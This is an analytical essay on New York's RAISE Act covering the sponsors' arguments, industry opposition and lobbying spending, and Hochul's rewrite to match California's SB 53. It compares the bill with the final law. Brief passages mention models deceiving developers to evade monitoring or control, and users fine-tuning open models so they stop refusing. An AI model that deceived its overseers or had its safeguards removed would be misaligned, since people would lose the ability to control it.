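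In the same statement, they said the two states could together create a "de facto national standard". The reasoning is that a company selling one product nationwide would rather write one safety framework than two. This prediction proved more accurate than most of his arguments, although New York had to move toward California's approach first. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute, concluded that the signed law "harmonizes directly with existing rules" and does not add to a patchwork of conflicting ones.

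### The incentive to cut corners

Gounardes argued that competition made a law necessary even if companies were already writing safety plans. He and Bores wrote in May that without legal protections, a company has an economic incentive to "cut corners or put profits over safety", and that some had already begun to do so.

Suppose two companies are about to release similar models, and one of them finds a problem that will take two months to fix. If it waits, it loses customers to its rival. Each company might prefer that both take the time to fix such problems, but neither can trust the other to do it. With a law that binds both, the careful company loses less by waiting.

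The article named no company that had cut corners, but it could have cited OpenAI. Gounardes was describing a problem in which a developer's safety standards depend on what its rivals do. A month earlier, OpenAI had revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It attached conditions, including that it publicly acknowledge the change.

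The bill would have weakened the incentive to cut corners but not removed it, although Gounardes claimed that it "ensures no one has an incentive to cut corners". Each company would still have written its own protocol, so one with low standards could have written a weak one. The only common minimum would have been a vague ban on unreasonable risk. The fines were also small compared with the potential rewards. A product that earns $1 billion a year brings in $10 million, the maximum penalty for a first violation, in less than four days. A court order to change course might have worried a company more than a fine.

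His case also depended on someone being able to find out when a company broke its promises. The City & State article presented the bill as "four simple responsibilities", two of which were an outside audit and protection for whistleblowers. The bill no longer included either when the Senate voted, but that day's press release still made the same argument about companies cutting corners for profit.

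### The closing window

Gounardes regularly said that little time was left. The May article quoted Anthropic's warning that "the window for proactive risk prevention is closing fast" and its call for governments to act by April 2026. Anthropic had made that call in October 2024, adding that states might have to act if Congress was too slow. New York finished its law just before the April deadline.

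Bores and Gounardes also predicted that within a few years AI models would "code themselves", noting that AI already wrote more than a quarter of Google's new code. Google had said its engineers reviewed and accepted that code, so the figure measured how much AI helped programmers and did not show that a model could build its successor.

From July onward, he claimed in statements that there was a "growing consensus among experts" that the time to deal with severe risks "may close soon". He cited two reports, but neither makes quite so strong a claim. The International AI Safety Report, which a panel under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025, did list the dangers that Gounardes quoted: disruption of the labor market, hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. But in the next sentence the panel wrote that experts disagreed, with some thinking such risks were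 decades away and others expecting large-scale harm within a few years. The panel made no policy recommendations. It warned that governments may adopt useless rules if they act before the evidence is clear, and may be unprepared if they wait.

This second point could have helped Gounardes. A duty to write plans and report incidents is a small burden if the dangers turn out to be remote, and it gives governments evidence they lack. That argument does not require consensus about timing.

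The other report came from California. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom had asked a group of academics for advice on regulating frontier AI, and they published their findings on 17 June 2025, five days after New York's vote. Gounardes quoted their remark that the opportunity to set up effective rules "may not remain open indefinitely", which is a weaker claim than saying it may close soon. The group's views on what a law should contain gave him more support than he mentioned, since it favored transparency and incident reporting. But it also favored outside assessment and whistleblower protection, the two duties that he and Bores had just removed from their bill.

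### Innovation and "Big Tech"

Gounardes always presented safety as good for the industry. According to the press release of 12 June, AI could "flourish" under the bill, and in September he called SB 53 "pro-safety and pro-innovation". He argued that AI must be safe and trustworthy to achieve its potential, presumably because people and businesses will hesitate to use a product they don't trust. He offered no evidence that safety laws increase trust in AI. His argument about cost was firmer, since writing a plan and keeping some records would add little to what the few companies covered were already spending. He and Bores also said the bill would help start-ups compete by making the biggest companies "play by the rules". Clark of Anthropic disagreed, calling the bill a "real risk to smaller companies".

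His tone toward the companies grew harsher as the wait for Hochul's decision went on. In May 2025 he and Bores had praised "responsible AI companies" for their promises. In July, in the same statement in which they said Altman was right, they accused "Big Tech and venture capitalists" of paying for a disinformation campaign against the bill. On 19 December, the day Hochul signed it, Gounardes said that "big tech oligarchs" were happy to put profits ahead of safety. The praise and the criticism aren't necessarily inconsistent, because if competition makes even a well-meaning company cut corners, he could quote its warnings and still distrust its lobbyists.

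In a statement that December, Gounardes said opponents had spent "millions" trying to kill the bill or water it down. The figures on record for its most active opponent, the American Innovators Network, are smaller. The lobbying group, backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in New York in 2025, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. It had also spent more than $100,000 since early June on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Other opponents spent money too, so the total may have reached the millions, but Gounardes did not say how he had counted it.

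## Who opposed the bill, and were their objections sound?

Trade associations and investors led the public campaign against the RAISE Act, while the companies it targeted mostly let groups that represent them argue on their behalf. Some opponents wanted to defeat the bill and others wanted to amend it. Gounardes and Bores cut the bill back shortly before the vote, so several objections concern provisions missing from the final text.

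On 12 May 2025, eight organizations sent legislative leaders a joint letter. They included Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. They opposed the bill outright in the R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025). About 30 venture capitalists wrote a milder letter on 29 May, reproduced in Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025). They asked legislators to reconsider the outside audits and the liability provisions, and offered to help with drafting. By 9 June, the sponsors had dropped the audits.

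The AI Alliance, which promotes openly available AI and includes Meta and IBM, wrote the next day that the bill was not ready. On 17 June, after the legislature passed it, NetChoice and CCIA called for a veto. Chamber of Progress said the bill would be "an eviction notice" for New York's AI start-ups, according to Transformer. Tech:NYC (2025) said it would squander the state's lead in AI.

Andreessen Horowitz was the most active investor opposing the bill. Anjney Midha, a general partner, called the act "yet another stupid, stupid state-level AI bill" that would help America's adversaries, according to Dazed. The firm also backed the American Innovators Network. In early June, the network was still urging lawmakers to revise the bill and others like it, according to City & State's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025). After the vote, the network asked the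 public to demand a veto.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic took no official position on the June 2025 bill, according to TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*. The day after the vote, Jack Clark, one of its founders, wrote on X that key definitions were too broad and that the 72-hour reporting deadline could produce a large number of reports about trivial incidents. He also objected that a company might have no chance to correct a weak safety plan before the state sued, and that a court could impose fines of millions of dollars for technical violations. Clark wanted a single national rule, and said that any state law should focus narrowly on transparency.

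Bores replied that New York's financial companies already had 72 hours to report cyber incidents, and that the first report could be short. He added that courts usually reserve maximum fines for severe violations, and that a guaranteed chance to correct mistakes would make enforcement ineffective. His answer on the deadline was convincing. Clark had a point about correcting paperwork, since a company that leaves a section out of its plan could fix it within weeks at little risk to anyone. A grace period makes less sense for a company that has already released a dangerous model, but the sponsors could have allowed one for documents alone.

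OpenAI signed none of these letters. Its president, Greg Brockman, used his own money to help fund a political campaign against Bores. When Hochul signed the act in December on condition that the legislature rewrite it, OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result and repeated their calls for a federal law.

### "Unreasonable risk"

The most serious objection to the bill's wording was to its ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, Hedger (2025) argued on NetChoice's behalf that this standard was dangerously ambiguous because no developer can foresee every misuse of a general-purpose model.

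A 1947 negligence case about a barge shows how a court might have applied it. Judge Learned Hand suggested that a careful person takes a precaution when it costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. For example, a model without a safeguard might have a one in 1,000 chance of contributing to an attack that kills 100 people. Federal agencies value preventing one death at about $13 million, so the expected loss is 0.001 × 100 × $13 million, or $1.3 million. Under Hand's test, the developer should add the safeguard if it costs less than that. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected loss is $13,000.

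Barge owners know roughly how often barges break loose, but nobody can say with confidence which of those two probabilities is more accurate for a new AI model. Two honest experts could therefore disagree by a factor of 100 about what the law required.

Salib, a law professor who describes himself as generally skeptical of AI regulation, gave the best reply in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025). He wrote that all laws contain vague terms, and that a flexible standard has advantages when nobody yet knows which precautions work best, because a detailed rule would require the wrong ones. This justifies asking developers to use "appropriate" safeguards in a plan they write themselves. It is a weaker defense of the ban, since a company might have to cancel a product worth billions because of a probability it could only guess at. The opponents were right about the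 ban, which Hochul later had removed, but their complaint has much less force against the duties to publish a plan, keep records and report incidents.

### The attorney general's discretion

*New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, raised a related objection. It argued that because the legislature had not said what made a risk unreasonable, the attorney general would decide, with little say for legislators or the public. The article got some basic facts wrong. It put the threshold for critical harm at 100 million people instead of 100, and said that the bill required yearly independent reviews, a requirement the sponsors had removed.

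Under the June 2025 bill, a judge would have decided whether a developer had broken the law. The bill gave the attorney general's office no power to write rules defining unreasonable risk. An attorney general could still have used the threat of a lawsuit to extract a settlement, and a company about to launch a product might have paid to avoid a delay. But the same is true of many New York laws that the office enforces.

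The legal scholar Kevin Frazier had nearly the opposite worry. According to Salib's summary, Frazier feared that the attorney general would have too few resources to enforce the law and would use them badly. This seems the more likely problem. The office would have had to judge tests on models that only a few hundred specialists understand well, and the bill gave it no outside auditors or dedicated staff.

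### Start-ups and the $100 million threshold

Opponents' weakest argument, though a popular one, was that the bill would crush start-ups. The American Innovators Network's *Protect New York's Tech Economy* said that "every startup will eventually be covered" because the $100 million threshold counted a company's lifetime spending, including all its research.

Spending did add up over time, but only the final training runs of frontier models counted toward the threshold. A start-up that spent $2 million a year training small models would never have reached it. The network also warned that more companies would qualify as training became more efficient, but cheaper training would have brought fewer companies under the cost condition.

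The network made a stronger objection when it pointed out that the bill covered distilled models costing as little as $5 million. But a start-up spending $6 million on each model would have had to distill 17 of them before the bill required anything of it.

The investors' own figures show that most start-ups were far below the bill's spending threshold. They counted more than 2,000 AI start-ups in New York City and over $27 billion of investment in the city's AI companies since 2019. That averages about $13.5 million per company, which has to cover salaries, rent and everything else. A few companies have raised far more, but even one that has raised $500 million rarely spends a fifth of it training one model.

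Gounardes told TechCrunch that Clark's criticism was misplaced, because he had designed the bill not to apply to small companies. He was nearly right. Transformer gives one possible exception, Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. It has few employees and no product, but the bill could have covered it if, as people suspect, it is training very large models. A company in that position has raised billions of dollars and can afford to write a safety plan.

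Some opponents also claimed that the bill regulated businesses that merely use AI. Marc Alessi, in Innovate Long Island's *New York needs balance in AI*, wrote that it would impose costs on small and medium-sized businesses that deploy the technology, but the bill placed no duties on them. The American Innovators Network's memo of early June warned of trouble for teachers, students and domestic violence services, but it covered several bills, and the RAISE Act placed no duties on any of these groups.

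### Open models and universities

Start-ups had more to fear from the bill's indirect effects. Many build their products on open models, whose weights anyone can download and run without paying the developer. In its letter, the AI Alliance (2025) predicted that developers would stop releasing large open models in New York, which it called a "de facto ban". It expected that local companies would then have to pay for closed models or use older ones.

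A company that runs its own model can refuse dangerous questions, watch for suspicious users and close their accounts. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this. A user with some skill can also train the model a little more on examples of compliance so that it stops refusing. The bill would have required the developer to test whether people could modify the model for harmful purposes, and would have barred its release if the risk was unreasonable. In practice, a large open model would have had to be reasonably safe even after someone removed its safeguards.

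The sponsors had already made one concession to open developers by leaving out SB 1047's shutdown requirement. They had no complete answer to the rest of the problem, because the bill was meant to catch models that are dangerous without safeguards. But the claim of a ban was exaggerated. Llama 3.1, the largest open model Meta had released by June 2025, took about 4 × 10^25 operations to train, less than half the bill's threshold, and DeepSeek's V3 took far fewer. The bill would have covered none of the leading open models that start-ups were using at the time, though it could have affected their successors.

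CCIA (2025) misleadingly warned that the bill would expose open developers to lawsuits over things they had not caused. Only the attorney general could have sued under it, and the bill excluded misuse that a developer could not have foreseen or reduced.

Hedger compared developers with carmakers, whom nobody holds liable when a driver speeds. But American courts have held since the 1960s that carmakers must design for foreseeable crashes, including those a driver causes, so Gounardes's favorite comparison still holds up fairly well. A better criticism is that engineers know how to make a car safer in a crash, but nobody has found a reliable way to protect an open model from modification.

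The bill posed little threat to universities because it exempted their academic research. The signatories of the May joint letter used the exemption to argue against the bill, asking why it spared Empire AI, a computing project shared by New York universities, if powerful models were so dangerous. A university's model above the threshold would indeed be as risky as a company's. But no university had come close to training one, and the sponsors had good reason to reassure academics who might otherwise have opposed the bill.

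### Would companies leave New York?

Critics also warned that developers might not offer their best models in New York, as ASIS International's *New York’s RAISE Act Would Require Security Protocols from Leading AI Developers* reports. Bores told TechCrunch that he saw no economic reason for a company to withhold them.

The threat has a precedent. In 2024, Meta kept image-reading versions of its Llama models out of the European Union, citing unpredictable regulation there. But New York has one of the largest state economies in the country, and its banks, law firms and media companies are valuable customers. A developer that withdrew would have lost them to avoid writing a plan that it needed anyway for Europe. California offers a partial test, since SB 53 took effect there in January 2026 and the leading companies still sell their models in the state. The test is only partial because New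 York's June 2025 bill would have banned the release of unreasonably risky models, which California never did.

### Conflicting state rules

NetChoice, Andreessen Horowitz and the American Innovators Network argued that a separate law in each state would create a patchwork that no developer could follow. This is a policy objection, distinct from the constitutional question of whether a state may regulate a national industry.

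The sponsors agreed that a federal law would be better than a state one. But Gounardes told Transformer that Congress "can't seem to legislate its way out of a paper bag", and Bores said that the best version of a law is "one that exists". Salib also defended state action, arguing that the first state law on catastrophic AI risk could not conflict with others because no state had yet passed one. Salib added that later states would find it easier to copy New York than to start again, and that Congress could still override state laws if they began to clash.

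His argument was strong in June but weaker by October, because California had acted first. SB 53 gave developers 15 days to report most serious incidents, while New York's bill gave them 72 hours. California applied its main duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, while New York based coverage on training spending. A company could have obeyed both laws by meeting the stricter rule on each point, but it would have needed two sets of legal advice. After the signing, the Carnegie Endowment found little conflict between the two laws, which made the opponents' complaint look exaggerated. But by then Hochul had moved New York's text toward California's, partly because of that complaint. Salib was right that states would copy each other, but New York copied California.

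### Regulating models or their uses

The signatories of the May letter wanted the state to punish specific misuses of AI instead of regulating the underlying models. The American Innovators Network added that New York's consumer protection, civil rights and criminal laws already apply when someone uses AI to do harm.

Regulating the use of AI rather than the models is sensible for most harms. A bank that rejects loan applicants because of their race breaks the law whatever software it uses, and regulators can order it to stop. This approach works badly for the disasters Gounardes had in mind. A man who plans to release a nerve agent already faces life in prison, and a new offense of doing it with AI would not deter him. If a model acts without instructions, there may be no user to punish. The developer is then the only party who can prevent the harm, which is the best reason for regulating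 models.

Opponents made a better case against how the bill chose which models to cover. The AI Alliance called the 10^26 threshold arbitrary, since smaller models were already competing with the largest, and declared the bill obsolete before the vote. This is a fair criticism of writing a fixed number into a statute, but it implies that the law would cover too few dangerous models, which is a weak reason to oppose having a law at all.

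Gounardes did not always engage with such arguments. When City & State asked about the network's campaign, he replied that AI's biggest investors had funded Trump's campaign, but did not address the memo. Bores did not address it either when he attacked Andreessen Horowitz for hiring Daniel Penny, a man acquitted over a death on the New York subway.

### How much did opponents spend?

Transformer found some of the opposition's spending in public records. Besides its lobbying contracts, the American Innovators Network spent almost $60,000 on Google ads against the RAISE Act and a similar sum on Facebook. Google showed its ads more than six million times. One lobbying firm, J Strategies, agreed to provide "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting supporters and organizing online petitions.

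The AI Alliance started its own ads on 23 November 2025, warning that the act would stifle job growth. In *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, Field (2025) estimated from Meta's public archive that they cost between $17,000 and $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people. The alliance's members include New York University, Cornell and Carnegie Mellon. Field asked the universities whether they knew about the campaign, and none answered.

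| Opponent | Spending on record in 2025 |
|---|---|
| American Innovators Network, lobbying contracts | More than $250,000 |
| American Innovators Network, Google ads | Almost $60,000 |
| American Innovators Network, Facebook ads | $57,000 to almost $70,000 |
| AI Alliance, Meta ads | $17,000 to $25,000 |

These sums total roughly $400,000, and part of that went toward fighting other AI bills. Lobbyists and their clients spent a record $384.8 million to influence state and city government that year, according to City & State's *NY lobbyists raked in a record $384.8 million last year* (2026), so the documented campaign made up about a tenth of one percent of that spending.

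The records support a figure of hundreds of thousands of dollars, though Gounardes's "millions" may still be right. Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). But lobbying reports generally list the bills a company worked on without dividing the money among them, so nobody outside the companies can say how much they spent on this one.

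Money doesn't explain all of the opposition. Bores told Transformer that he had sent the leading AI companies a draft in 2024 and another that December, and that some had responded with substantial comments. He said venture capital groups in California had declined to suggest specific edits and then paid for a campaign against the bill. His account undercuts Chamber of Progress's complaint that the sponsors had rushed.

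### The campaign against Bores

Bores entered a congressional race in 2025, and that November Leading the Future chose him as its first target. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Its backers formed it in August 2025 with more than $100 million in initial funding. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million, and the two founders of Andreessen Horowitz gave $12.5 million each, according to Tech Brew (2026).

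Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, was running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. An early ad warned that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork" and crush innovation, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Leading the Future spent $8.15 million against him through a subsidiary called Think Big, according to The Verge (2026). Groups favoring AI regulation, some with money from Anthropic, then spent $19.4 million supporting him.

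Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly, won the primary on 23 June 2026 with 39 percent of the vote, and Bores finished second. The result is weak evidence of whether the ads worked, because Lasher was already expected to win and had the support of a super PAC to which former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million (Rogelberg 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Bores was far behind the leading candidates when Leading the Future attacked him, according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, so the group probably helped to make him famous.

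It also gained nothing on policy, because Lasher had supported the RAISE Act too. Newsday (2026) reports that the group had opposed the original proposal but had by then accepted the version that Hochul signed. Adam Kovacevich, who founded Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. On that reading, Leading the Future wanted to make legislators elsewhere hesitate to write a similar bill.

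### Supporters and polls

The bill's supporters included labor groups, some start-ups and investors, and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. On 12 December 2025, more than 150 New York parents asked Hochul to sign the bill as the legislature had passed it. Some had lost children and blamed chatbots and social media.

Supporters exaggerated too. In the letter published by the Tech Oversight Project (2025), the parents wrote that the bill would stop a company from releasing a model that encouraged minors to harm themselves. The bill did not do this, because self-harm by individual users fell far outside its definition of critical harm. The American Innovators Network was closer to the truth in saying that the bill would do little for children's safety.

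The sponsors' allies often cited a poll in which 84 percent of New Yorkers supported the RAISE Act and 8 percent opposed it. Beacon Research surveyed 1,002 registered voters online between 15 and 20 May 2025, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. Shelter (2025), who heads the firm, reported the results in *NEW POLL*, an article marked as sponsored content. He did not name the client or give the wording of the question. His description of the bill mentions threats to the power grid and automated crime but none of the arguments against it. If the question described the bill the same way, a large majority was almost certain. The poll also took place while the bill still required outside audits.

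Support for safety rules in general seems real. In March 2026, the Siena Research Institute's *NY Split on Pros and Cons of AI* found that New Yorkers thought, by 43 percent to 37, that AI's disadvantages were too great. The institute asked 810 residents about AI in general, not the RAISE Act.

Shelter also reported that 64 percent of voters would be more likely to support a candidate who backed the act. That is harder to believe. Rogelberg reports that when the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 Americans to rank political issues, AI came 29th out of 39, though it had risen in importance faster than any other issue.

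## What did Governor Hochul change before it became law?

Hochul replaced nearly all of the June 2025 bill with language from California's SB 53, and Gounardes and Bores then negotiated some stricter provisions into her version. She signed the legislature's original text on 19 December 2025, after lawmakers agreed to pass the revised version in 2026.

### From June to December

After both houses pass a bill, New York's legislature can wait to send it to the governor. It usually delivers bills in batches over the rest of the year, in an order it settles with the governor's staff, who use the time to study the bills and ask for changes. Once a bill arrives, the governor has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on it. PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* says the RAISE Act was delivered on 9 December, so Hochul had until 20 December.

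The long wait helped the bill's opponents. In June, no other state had a law on frontier AI for Hochul to copy. By December she had California's SB 53, signed by Gavin Newsom, another Democratic governor. California lawmakers had already changed that bill significantly at the developers' request, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), a reprint of a City & State report. Gounardes and Bores had praised SB 53 the day Newsom signed it, so they could hardly call it a bad law and could only argue that New York should go further.

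### The redline

On 9 December, Hochul's office sent back a marked-up copy of the bill that crossed out the entire text and replaced it with language taken almost word for word from SB 53. Lapowsky broke the story in Transformer with *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, relying on two people who had read the document. Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) confirmed the main point after its reporter saw the proposal.

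Hochul's redline removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and the clause on distilled models. It capped fines at $1 million, defined a large developer by revenue instead of spending on computing, and gave companies 15 days to report an incident. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) quoted a person familiar with the talks as saying that the new text didn't require companies to report security incidents. That can't be literally true, since SB 53 requires incident reports, as the same article explains. The person may have meant that many events reportable under the June 2025 bill no longer counted.

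Lapowsky's sources, who did not want to be named, plainly preferred the legislature's version. One saw little difference between signing the redline and vetoing the bill. This criticism was reasonable, because the largest developers already had to follow the same rules in California, and copying them would mainly have let New York's attorney general punish violations too.

Another source complained that removing the distillation clause "let China off the hook", because the clause would have covered companies such as DeepSeek. But the bill's spending test would have exempted low-cost imitators, so the clause could have affected only Chinese developers with big budgets, and only if New York could have collected fines from them.

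### Why Hochul wanted California's text

One source told Lapowsky that the super PAC Leading the Future had probably scared the governor. The source called this a gut reaction, and the timing only modestly supports it. The group had named Bores as a target in November, but its ads against him began the same week Hochul sent the redline, so they are unlikely to have shaped a document that long. On the other side, Bores had recently raised $250,000 for Hochul's campaign at a fundraiser he held. Her spokesperson said that donations had no effect on her decisions.

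Hochul's reason, given in the approval message she issued when she signed the bill, was that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). This fairly describes the ban on unreasonable risk, but it doesn't explain why she crossed out everything else, including the size test, which was quite specific.

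Her wish for uniform rules explains more. When she signed, she said the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). On 8 December she told reporters it would be "devastating" if the federal government stopped governors from protecting their citizens. Three days later President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Hochul acknowledged that the order was part of her decision, according to WSHU's *Gov. Kathy Hochul wants to soften New York’s AI bill* (2025). Matching California made it harder to accuse New York of adding to a patchwork of state laws.

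It is unclear what part the trade group Tech:NYC played in this. Lapowsky's sources said that Hochul's proposal went beyond what the group had sought, and that the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to that of California's SB 53. Tech:NYC declined to comment to Lapowsky. A few days later its president, Julie Samuels, told WSHU that California's law was workable and that New York should copy it.

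### Ten days of bargaining

Route Fifty reports that the two sides were stuck at first because the governor treated her proposal as a best offer and the legislators could not accept it. Bores publicly defended the ban by comparing AI developers with tobacco companies, which learned early that cigarettes cause cancer and kept selling them. He told WSHU that a company should not release a model if its own tests showed an unreasonable risk.

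Neither side had much to gain from a veto. Gounardes and Bores would have had to start again in 2026, and Hochul, who was running for re-election that year, would have had to explain why she had blocked a safety bill that almost every senator supported.

The sponsors accepted California's text as the base and won several changes to it:

- Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and the clock also starts when they reasonably believe one has happened.
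- Safety frameworks must describe "in detail" how a company "handles" its risks, where California's law asks how it "approaches" them.
- A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services administers the law.
- The maximum fine for repeat violations is $3 million, where Hochul had proposed $1 million.

The wording changes are small but could matter in court. A company can describe its approach to a risk in a few general sentences. If it must describe in detail how it handles the risk, the attorney general has a better chance of showing that a vague document breaks the law.

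### A signature with conditions

A New York governor must sign or veto an ordinary bill as a whole, but governors get around this with chapter amendments. Each new law receives a chapter number for that year, and the RAISE Act became chapter 699 of the laws of 2025. In return for the governor's signature, legislators promise to pass a second bill that amends the new chapter. No court can enforce the promise, but legislators have good reason to keep it, since they need the governor's signature on their next bill. Berman and Oberfield note that Hochul has used this process actively.

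On 19 December, Hochul signed the legislature's text, including the ban she had insisted on removing. Ha (2025), in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, describes the arrangement, citing the New York Times. The arrangement confused people who read the new law. On 5 January, A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026) told the law firm's clients that New York prohibited the deployment of unreasonably risky models and allowed fines of up to $30 million. It also said that lawmakers had reportedly agreed to changes and that the governor had announced lower fines.

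Bores introduced the amendment in the Assembly on 6 January 2026, the day before the new session opened, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). Gounardes introduced the Senate version two days later. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026) reports that the Senate passed it on 28 January by 58 votes to 1, the same margin as in June, and that the Assembly passed it on 11 March. Hochul signed it on 27 March.

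The original text was to take effect on 19 March, but the amendment that postponed the start did not become law until eight days later. On a literal reading, the June 2025 bill was in force for those eight days, with its ban and its $10 million fines. This made no practical difference, because both houses had already voted to repeal it.

### The June 2025 bill and the final law compared

The amendment, the New York State Assembly's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals and replaces the whole article that the June 2025 bill created.

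| Subject | June 2025 bill | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models, including some distilled models | Full duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million; lighter duties for smaller ones; no clause on distilled models |
| Harm threshold | Death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident |
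| Duty to withhold dangerous models | Yes, if release would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
| Incident reporting | Within 72 hours, including events that only showed an increased risk | Within 72 hours, but mostly for events that have already hurt someone |
| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million, plus court orders | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Enforcing body | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services that receives reports and writes rules |
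| Effective date | 90 days after signing (19 March 2026) | 1 January 2027 |

### The ban on dangerous releases

The amendment does not require developers to withhold a dangerous model. It bars deployment only when a large frontier developer has not filed a disclosure statement with the new office and paid its share of the office's costs, regardless of how dangerous the model is.

If a company's tests showed that its new model could help a novice make a nerve agent, the June 2025 bill would have let the attorney general ask a court to stop the release. Under the final law, the company may release the model after publishing a summary of the test results.

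The final law has a partial substitute. A large frontier developer must comply with its own safety framework, and the attorney general can seek a fine if it doesn't. If the framework commits the company to holding back a model that passes a certain threshold, releasing that model breaks the law. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Because a company that makes fewer commitments has fewer to violate, the law may reward vague ones, although the requirement to describe them in detail limits this.

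Hochul removed the ban, which critics had called vague. She could have narrowed it instead, for example by barring release only when a company's own test results had crossed its published threshold.

### Revenue instead of spending

Revenue is easier to check than spending on computing because companies already calculate it for their accounts. The June 2025 bill relied on a developer's own estimate of its computing costs. Any foundation model that takes more than 10^26 operations now counts as a frontier model, even if it costs $100 million or less, so models won't fall outside the definition as chips get cheaper. The $500 million revenue test also includes affiliates, so a large company can't avoid the full duties by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary.

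Revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a developer's models are. An AI laboratory can raise billions of dollars from investors and train a very capable model before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence could be one such laboratory. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* concludes that the amendment narrows the group of developers with additional obligations.

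Smaller frontier developers must still report critical safety incidents and publish basic information about each new model. But the clause on fines mentions only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that ignored these duties would face no fine under it.

The removal of the distillation clause matters most for the big companies, because the clause applied to them. The $6 million copy in the earlier example would now fall outside the law unless its own training took more than 10^26 operations. The final law counts the computing a developer uses to fine-tune or otherwise modify an existing foundation model, but when a student model is trained from scratch on a teacher's answers, the computing used to train the teacher doesn't count toward the student's total.

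### Harm and incident reports

The harm threshold became stricter for developers in one respect, because a disaster that killed 60 people could meet the final law's definition but not the June 2025 bill's. The definition now also lists cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's or user's control. It still doesn't cover a hospital cyberattack that criminals direct themselves.

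Other changes narrowed the harms covered. The harm must come from one incident, so a series of smaller attacks may not count, however many people they kill in total. Harm from a model acting on its own counts only if the model commits a cyberattack or one of a few listed crimes, such as murder or theft, whereas the June 2025 bill included almost any serious crime. The lower casualty threshold also has less effect than it would have had in June, because it no longer triggers a ban.

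The final law kept Gounardes and Bores's deadline for reporting incidents but removed most of what it applied to. Under the June 2025 bill, a company would have had to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm. Under the final law, stolen weights or a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The only listed event that requires a report before anyone is hurt is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

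A company whose model has been stolen may therefore owe the state no incident report for months, until someone is injured, and then have 72 hours to file one. With the June list of events, even a 15-day deadline would have given New York earlier warning of such a theft than the 72-hour deadline in the final law.

### Fines, records and the new office

The amendment cut the fines to a tenth of their former size. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that can be fined for breaking its safety framework, takes in $1 million in about 18 hours. The amendment also removed the clause that let the attorney general seek a court order against a violator. The attorney general may still be able to seek some orders, because the amendment leaves other laws in place and the office has a general power to seek them against businesses that repeatedly break the law.

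Two smaller cuts got less attention. The final law drops the requirement that companies keep test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. It also gives the state no express right to see the passages that companies black out of their published safety plans, though companies must keep the hidden text for five years.

In return, New York got a dedicated office with the power to write rules. The office can consider additional reporting requirements, such as making companies send it their safety frameworks, and it charges large developers for its costs. Its rules could restore some of what the negotiations removed, but they probably could not ban risky releases, because the law is about disclosure.

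California's text also brought improvements that the sponsors had not asked for in June 2025. Their bill would not have required companies to publish the results of safety tests. The final law requires a large frontier developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results whenever it releases a new frontier model, and to send the office regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of such models. The public will probably learn more about each model than it would have under the June bill.

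### Was it an "enormous win"?

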